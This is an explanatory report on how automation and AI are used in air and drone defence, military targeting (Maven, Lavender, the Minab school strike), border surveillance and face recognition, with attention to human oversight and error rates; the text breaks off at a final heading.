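The crew of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can also abort an interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir and analysis by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, is a ship's last defence, so its crew has the least time to intervene.

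Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Operators normally select the weapon, but crews can also enter rules, known as doctrine, that trigger automatic reactions. A crew might, for example, approve attacks in advance on any object that approaches at an altitude below 50 metres and a speed above 600 metres per second without answering the identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

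Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, mainly intercepts short-range rockets. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, and the system doesn't fire at those heading for open ground, to save interceptors. Public accounts usually describe an operator who approves the launch, but the operator depends on the software's prediction because nobody could calculate dozens of landing points in a few seconds.

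### Iran Air 655: a crew misreads its system

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes.

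A sailor selected the airliner on his screen, but the search area of his IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds, because an operator had to move it by hand. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and it kept that label.

Another sailor then reported, more and more loudly, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Aegis showed it climbing throughout, and it was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship launched its first missile. The officer advising the captain passed on the false report without checking his own display. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

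The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", which means bending new evidence to fit an expected story. It found that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Senior reviewers disagreed about how much the last report, which wrongly described the aircraft as descending, had mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

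The design of Aegis contributed too. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed, and Crowe recommended better displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and disciplined nobody. The inquiry's judgement that Iran shared the blame is weaker evidence than the taped data, because American officers were investigating their own side.

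### Patriot in 2003: crews trust their system

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado descending to its base. The software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

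The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the aircrew could not see. The battery had not loaded one set of IFF codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew had also learned to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

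Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing. This safeguard contributed to the next accident. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no missile with its own radar and homed in on a US Navy F-18.

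The two shootings made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and a probable ninth, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The panel counted about 41,000 friendly flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Sixty batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would produce two false targets in two million chances.

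The panel recommended more operator control. An Army briefing had already urged crews to run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After the F-18 shooting, the Air Force let batteries fire only with its specific permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, but none came after the rule took effect, so it was never tested in the war. He also doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, because they must stay alert for hours and then judge an unfamiliar situation in seconds. A later section covers related experiments on automation bias.

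### How automatic is defence against drones?

A long-range attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes over nine minutes to fly 28 kilometres. Small drones leave less time, because radar may detect them only when they are close and may not distinguish them from birds. Many drones at once can also overwhelm a crew that would easily handle one.

Ukraine uses fast interceptor drones that ram attack drones or explode beside them. Radar operators direct a pilot to the target, and some models use automatic guidance for the final approach. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour needs about two and a half minutes to catch a drone 5 kilometres ahead that is flying at 180, which gives a person time to approve the attack.

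A laser heats one drone until a part fails. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), two supporters of American missile defence stress that a laser has to stay on one target for seconds, so the order in which it attacks targets matters. Suppose a laser can reach 2 kilometres, drones approach at 30 metres per second, and each takes 7 seconds to aim at and destroy. The laser can stop nine before the rest arrive. If an operator spends another 5 seconds approving each shot, the laser can stop only five. The operator could approve the whole group at once, but would then no longer judge each object separately.

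A microwave weapon sends out a wide pulse that can disable the electronics of many drones at once. The American manufacturer Epirus said that its Leonidas system disabled 49 drones with one pulse in a demonstration in August 2025. The operator has to decide whether everything in the beam is a legitimate target, because the pulse can also disable friendly drones.

In 2026 software commonly handles detection, tracking and aiming, while people still approve many attacks. Retired Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, a former head of Army missile defence, said in October that existing systems could not fully cope with coordinated swarms or the demands on operators, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*.

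Failing to fire can be as deadly as firing at the wrong target. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers. The month before, drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected the drones but could not tell their purpose. They also write that nobody had the authority to act, and faster software would not have given anyone that authority.

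### Who may bring down a drone at home?

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a stadium guard who shoots one down may be committing a federal crime. In 2018 Congress gave the homeland security and justice departments limited powers to stop drones, and the Pentagon has powers to protect its own sites. A December 2025 law extended some of these powers to state and local police who complete federal training, in time for the 2026 football World Cup.

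Even a trained officer may have good reason not to act against a drone. Without air resistance, a drone falling from 100 metres would hit a crowd below at 160 kilometres an hour. Jamming can disrupt other radio equipment, and a laser beam that misses its target may dazzle a pilot. When drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for almost four hours in September 2025, Danish police said they had not shot the drones down because of the passengers, aircraft and fuel nearby.

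In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used a military laser near El Paso, Texas, against what it thought was a drug cartel's drone. An unnamed official told NPR that the object now appeared to have been a party balloon (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). The Trump administration said that a cartel drone had entered American airspace, but the local congresswoman disputed this.

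The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, then closed the airspace over the city and said the closure would last ten days. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that the border agency fired without first telling the FAA. The FAA reopened the airspace within hours, but medical flights had already diverted to an airport 45 miles away.

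Two weeks later, the military used the laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to the border agency, according to lawmakers cited in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026). The FAA closed more airspace, then tested the laser's safety with the Pentagon. The reports don't suggest that the laser fired by itself in either case. People made the decisions, but they identified targets poorly and their agencies coordinated poorly.

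The military has since used lasers more often. In late August, a task force used a laser to disable three drones in the Rio Grande Valley (Corpi, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*, 2026). Officials soon reported 11 drones brought down in less than two weeks and a 75 percent fall in drones probing the border (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026). The fall may be real, but two weeks is a short period, and smugglers may have paused or moved elsewhere.

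In October the government restricted drone flights below 400 feet within 1.15 miles of the border, as Gallegos (2026) reports in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*. With fewer lawful drones there, an unknown one is more likely to be a smuggler's. The rule does not address balloons, and the laser's operator still needs to be able to identify the government's own drones.

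### Golden Dome and human approval

Golden Dome is a planned shield over the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025. The plan combines sensors in space with interceptors on the ground and in orbit, linked by shared command software. The Pentagon estimates the cost at $185 billion (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). The Congressional Budget Office estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, says that estimate did not reflect what he is building.

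The time available for approval depends on where in a missile's flight the interceptor hits it. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, but its engines may burn for only three minutes, and interceptors in orbit must hit it within that time to destroy it before it releases warheads and decoys. If sensors need 45 seconds to confirm a launch and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to cover 500 kilometres, 35 seconds remain for the decision, about as long as a ship's crew has against a fast missile. A mistake could be far more serious than one made on a ship, because the target might be another country's satellite launch.

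Guetlein said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that nobody could approve every shot in a large attack, but they ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which attacks the software must not then carry out. They want officials to write and rehearse rules for both in advance, and cite as a model Israel's public warning system, which can sound an alarm within seconds of a radar detection without human approval. The comparison supports rehearsal more than automatic fire, because a false alarm sends people to shelters while a mistaken launch can destroy somebody's rocket.

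In Defense News' *Army eyes artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano of the US Army described one way to divide the work between operators and software. Engineers would list every task operators perform and the data behind each decision, then write software for those tasks. At set "trigger points" the software would have to return the decision to a person, which works only if that person still has time to make it.

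A proposal from ARI, an American AI policy group, would require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. It exempts time-critical defences, which would probably include much of Golden Dome. Five seconds is a seventh of the 35 seconds in the example above, and an operator could do little in that time except notice an obvious error.

The first large Golden Dome tests covered command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve companies are developing prototypes of the orbiting interceptors, but the Pentagon has not decided whether to produce them, and Guetlein has warned that the programme will stop without new money from Congress. The first stage, due by 2028, is meant to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike on the country's leadership.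 Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that this stage could amount to the existing interceptors in Alaska with some additions. Those interceptors strike warheads coasting through space, so a crew has minutes rather than seconds to approve a launch.

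## How does software help to choose what is struck?

Staff planning air strikes choose what to attack, unlike an air-defence crew, which has to react to whatever is flying towards it. Choosing used to take hours or even months. Decision-support software has cut much of this work to minutes. A person still approves the strike, but often picks the target from a list that software has helped to assemble.

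### One target, from image to order

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, brings together satellite images, radar data, intercepted communications and written records. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If a satellite photographs a lorry beside a farm shed, an image classifier might label the lorry a missile launcher, and a yellow box would appear around it on the user's screen.

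The next job is to work out which reports concern the same object. If an intercepted radio call can be located only to within 500 metres, it may have come from the lorry or from a house down the road. Maven's exact method is not public, but a standard way to combine matching reports is

odds of a launcher = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂

where each *L* is how many times more often that evidence turns up with a launcher than with an ordinary lorry. If 1 lorry in 100 in the area is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99. An image with an *L* of 20 and a radio call with an *L* of 10 raise them to 200 to 99, or about 67 percent. This works only if the two reports are independent. If the second merely repeats the first, the correct figure is 17 percent. An old database entry copied into several files can therefore look like strong confirmation.

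Once a user selects the lorry, the software lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. It may rank a jet that is ten minutes away with a large bomb above a drone that is 25 minutes away with a small missile. A planner worried about the farmhouse might prefer the drone's smaller missile, so it matters which factors the ranking includes.

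The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. American doctrine leaves the decision to a commander, who must distinguish military from civilian objects. Target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began with labelling drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including its image classifiers. The Maven Smart System is the platform that combines the classifiers' labels with other data.

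In early 2024 the United States bombed sites in Iraq after the attack on Tower 22, its base in Jordan. Central Command's chief technology officer then said that computer vision had helped to find the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such public statement by the United States about individual strikes.

In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. The assessment compares an exercise with a war, but even a much smaller saving in staff would be large. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but figures on speed and staffing do not show that rigour is maintained. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects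 correctly, against 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Its classifiers may have improved since then.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users, based on an older figure of 20,000 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

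### What language models add

Large language models, which Palantir added to Maven in late 2024, work mainly with text rather than images. The first to go into service was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS and other published accounts describe four main uses:

| Use | What the user gets | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A digest of the documents about a site | It omits the one report that contradicts the others |
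| Query | An answer to a question typed in ordinary language | It relies on an outdated record |
| Options | Proposed courses of action | It leaves out a safer alternative |
| Draft | A first list of targets, sorted by type and importance | It includes a site that is no longer military |

Language models can also look for patterns across thousands of image detections and help staff apply the rules for sharing intelligence with allies. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published measurement supports either number.

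### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used several programs to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that may belong to an enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst. Lavender is a database of men with suspected links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that its target directorate produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza previously. The Gospel accounted for only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that 11-day war, so Kohavi's figure probably covers the whole directorate, which employs hundreds of people. By early November 2023, a month into the next war, the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets.

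A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington research group, found a flaw in the Gospel's training data. Analysts had thrown away intelligence on places they had judged not to be targets, so the developers had plenty of examples of targets but few of the harmless sites that resemble them. A classifier needs examples of both to learn the difference.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which shared the accounts with The Guardian in 2024. The officers alleged that:

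- Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men.
- The military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding that 90 percent of the entries were correct.
- One officer spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like a "stamp of approval".
- Forces often bombed low-ranking suspects at home, with unguided bombs that killed everyone inside. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked when they returned there.

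If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. The military did not attack everyone listed, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. It also depends on whom the checkers counted as a member. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. One of the officers said that a junior militant did not justify a longer investigation in wartime.

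The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the officers therefore agree that the database exists and that a person checks its output before a strike. They disagree on whether it classifies people and how careful the checks are. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly agree, but the 20-second figure comes from one person describing his or her own work. The military's rules require an independent check, but that is not evidence that analysts carried it out.

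Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also reports poor data. It cites the organisation's own research, which found that four Israeli digital tools, not all of which use AI, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. CSIS gives the number of US forces' targets for the first day, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) has Central Command's count for 11 March, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House's total for the first 38 days.

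| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Within 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| 28 February to 11 March | 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

These are counts of targets struck. The number of targets that software proposed and people rejected is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the review was. According to CSIS, the first day's total was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But many of those targets came from lists that staff had compiled over decades, so the total is a poor measure of what the software found.

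*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target or only displayed it on a map. Stanley said in March that Maven combined intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster.

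Claude's part is less clear. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, first reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Its later article says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that seems to be the number struck. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. The accounts are compatible if Maven as a whole proposed the targets and Claude handled the text. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute over limits on its use.

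### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

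The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. Weapons analysts used fragments to identify the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. The investigation's report has not been published, so its findings are known only through these unnamed officials and other leaks.

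They describe an error that began years earlier. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Between 2013 and 2016 the site gained a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field, according to Just Security. An intelligence analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The old database still listed the school as a military site.

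The wrong label entered Maven along with the labels of other possible targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, planners, lawyers and commanders all took part in the process that followed. They had days to reassess and approve more than 1,000 targets, work that used to take weeks or months. It is not clear whether anyone requested the optional vetting.

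Nobody from the teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the government had ended the programme behind those teams in 2025.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources also blamed people. But by September, officials involved in the investigation were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

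CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if some staff saw and disregarded them while others trusted Maven too much.

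People created the false label and failed to correct it. The evidence does not show that AI identified the school as a target or decided to attack it. Software probably contributed by carrying the label forward and by making it possible to prepare so many targets so quickly. There is no public evidence that Claude handled any document about the school.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the internal report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the inquiry as nearly complete for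 months, but the Pentagon said it was still under way.

### The agent network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is due to add software agents to command systems such as Maven. An agent can carry out a series of steps by itself, such as searching several databases, comparing the results and preparing a proposal, whereas a language model in a chat window responds to a user's questions.

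The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the network's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". It also says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are among the builders. The first uses will include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, and CDAO, the Pentagon office in charge, plans to deploy the first targeting agents within a year of launch.

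A commander who chooses among three options has selected the target under the Pentagon's definition, even though AI agents will have selected those three options and perhaps which events to flag in the first place. If the agents miss a report that a building is now a clinic, the commander may have no reason to ask about it.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a technology executive's 2025 argument that language models cannot reliably do tasks that need more computation than they can perform. This is a weak objection to agents, which can work through a problem in many steps and hand calculations to other programs. In the same article, a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme raises a more practical worry. Offices across the department are building their own agents, and the official expects governing them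 all to be nearly impossible.

### More care or more strikes?

Supporters argue with good reason that software could prevent some mistakes. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. In Minab, an automatic comparison with public maps might have flagged the school, which Reuters found listed even among Iranian businesses. Software can also show planners where civilians are, and the hours it saves could go into checking.

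Critics reply that armed forces use the saved time to attack more targets. Suppose a staff strikes 100 targets a day and 2 percent are mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, mistakes rise from two a day to ten. But a faster campaign may also end sooner. If the list is fixed at 10,000 targets, the slower staff would make 200 mistakes in 100 days and the faster one 100 in ten days. The total number of mistakes therefore depends largely on whether software makes the list longer or only helps a staff get through it faster.

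In Gaza, software probably made the list of targets longer. Israel's air force had run out of targets in earlier wars, and the intelligence officers said that Lavender helped the military pursue junior members whom it would previously have left alone. In Iran, many of the first targets were already on American lists, so the software more clearly affected the time available to check each one. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that creates time pressure by using AI cannot use that pressure to excuse skipping precautions. It wants governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have adopted safeguards.

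So far there is much better evidence that the software increases the pace of strikes than that it protects civilians. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike on similar targets with and without the software, but neither military has published one. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, also blames a shortage of skilled people. He told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that commands had no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence.

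After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies.

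## What does AI do at borders, at airports and in policing?

Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, also builds software that American immigration officers use to decide where to make arrests. Its customer is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The January 2026 edition lists more than 200, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the borders, reported 83 of them, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, reported 51, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Four kinds of task matter most here:

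| Task | Input | Output | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a border | Radar, camera and drone data | An alert labelled person, animal or vehicle | Checks the image and sends a patrol |
| Matching faces | A photograph and a gallery of known faces | A match or a list of candidates | Admits, stops or investigates the person |
| Scoring risk | Bookings, cargo lists, visa forms | A score or a flag | Decides whether to question, search or refuse |
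| Combining records | Addresses and government and commercial data | A map of people, with a file on each | Chooses whom or where to visit |

### Towers, drones and detours

On a typical surveillance tower, a radar detects movement, a camera turns towards it and a classifier labels the object in view. One supplier trained its models on what agents had encountered at the border over the last 10 to 20 years, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). The labels include a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle and a person with a backpack that may hold contraband, though the camera can't show what is inside the backpack.

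Towers may detect people well without increasing the number caught. Washington Technology cites several studies that found towers alone do not raise the rate of apprehensions. One of them, a 2020 RAND study, found that towers in some places made it harder for agents to catch people because crossers deliberately avoided the towers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 people cross a valley and agents catch half of them. After a tower goes up, 400 still use the valley and agents catch 80 percent, or 320. The other 600 cross through the mountains instead, where agents catch 30 percent, or 180. Agents still catch 500 people in total, even though fewer people cross the valley and a larger share of them are caught.

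Detours around surveillance can be deadly. In a 2019 study in the Journal of Borderlands Studies, the geographer Samuel Chambers and three colleagues estimated how much energy a walker would use on each route through one busy corridor in the Arizona desert. They compared the routes with the positions of surveillance equipment and of human remains. The three were significantly correlated, which fits the theory that surveillance pushes people onto harder ground but does not prove it, because patrols and fences also affect where people walk. Official data are a weak basis for a better test. GAO reported in 2026 that the Border Patrol had not changed how it records deaths and rescues since a 2025 audit.

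Total apprehensions are an even weaker measure of how well the equipment works. CBP added surveillance technology along the Canadian border over five years. Apprehensions there rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, then fell in fiscal 2025 and stayed low, according to GAO. Changes in migration and policy probably explain most of that rise and fall.

Frontex, the European Union's border agency, has flown a large drone from Malta since 2021. Its operators pass the positions of migrant boats to rescue authorities, including Libya's. Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics found in 2022 that Libyan forces tended to intercept more boats on days when the drone flew longer, but they found no meaningful effect on the death rate. Frontex says its flights save lives. They may have saved people on particular boats, but the correlation suggests that their main effect was to return people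 to Libya.

### Matching faces

Face-recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates how similar two templates are. *Verification* compares one face with one photograph, as at a passport gate. *Identification* searches a gallery that may hold millions of people. When nobody reviews the results, the software reports only scores above a threshold. In a police investigation the threshold may be zero, as Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute, explains in *Face Recognition* (2026). The software then returns the most similar faces for a person to review, even if the culprit is not in the gallery.

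Face recognition is easier at airports, because travellers face the camera in good light. American citizens entering the United States may decline it, and if they take part, the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. Other travellers must take part, and the government keeps their photographs for 75 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The European Union began replacing passport stamps in October 2025 with a system that records the faces and fingerprints of most short-stay visitors.

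In NIST's tests, accuracy depended heavily on the photographs. By March 2026 the best algorithm for comparing two police mugshots missed about one true match in 500, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million. The best mugshot algorithm missed about one in 30 when it matched kiosk pictures with visa photographs, the Federation of American Scientists reports. In August a supplier, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it had achieved top performance in the latest search test.

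Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people, and in 2026 leading algorithms could find it from a photograph taken in full profile. He expects a search to succeed every time if the algorithm is recent, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is unmanipulated and reasonably good. Twins and very small images remain a problem. In one of his examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels scored as highly similar to a different person, so a grainy picture from a security camera can produce a strong false match instead of no match.

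False matches are also much more common for some groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that, among ten leading algorithms, the false-match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. This happens even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that developers trained the software on too few faces from a group. The chief scientist of a leading supplier told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups is only about 1.5-fold in practice. NIST's figures deserve more weight because they come from a large independent test, though the test used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.

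### Ten wanted people among a million

Suppose a million travellers pass a camera and ten of them are wanted. If the software falsely flags 0.1 percent of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alerts. Even if it also finds all ten wanted people, the share of alerts that are right is

10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The software already finds everyone, so its hit rate cannot improve, but a lower false-alert rate would make its alerts much more reliable. At a rate of 0.0003 percent, there would be only three false alerts, and ten of 13 alerts would be right.

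A longer watchlist makes a low false-alert rate harder to achieve. If each comparison has a small probability *f* of a false match, a passer-by compared with *N* people has roughly an *N* × *f* chance of triggering a false alert. With 5,000 names on the list, keeping that chance to 0.1 percent requires *f* to be about one in five million.

Britain's Home Office tried live facial recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, with up to 4,868 people on the watchlist and a target false-alert rate of 0.1 percent. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, leading to one arrest and no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The target rate would have meant seven or eight false alerts, so the system did better than planned. But having no false alerts in 7,500 scans is still compatible with a rate of about 0.04 percent, or 400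 false alerts per million travellers.

London's police have far more data. From September 2024 to September 2025, their live facial recognition cameras led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports a false-alert rate of 0.0003 percent across more than three million faces, or about ten false alerts. Police made one arrest for roughly every 3,100 faces, so wanted people were much more common than in the example above.

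The railway police, by contrast, scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. At the London force's rate, that many scans would have led to about 100 arrests. The watchlists and locations probably explain the difference more than the software does. The railway police have since extended the trial to the Underground, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

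None of these street figures shows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To count them, testers need to know who in the crowd is on the watchlist, as they do in the trials that Britain's National Physical Laboratory runs for the police.

Eight of the London force's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. But by the usual 5 percent standard, that would be true only if at least close to half of the people scanned were Black. In the 2021 census, 13.5 percent of Londoners were Black. The share may be higher where the cameras operate, so the force would need to publish the ethnic makeup of the people scanned to show whether the imbalance is significant.

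### When a match leads to an arrest

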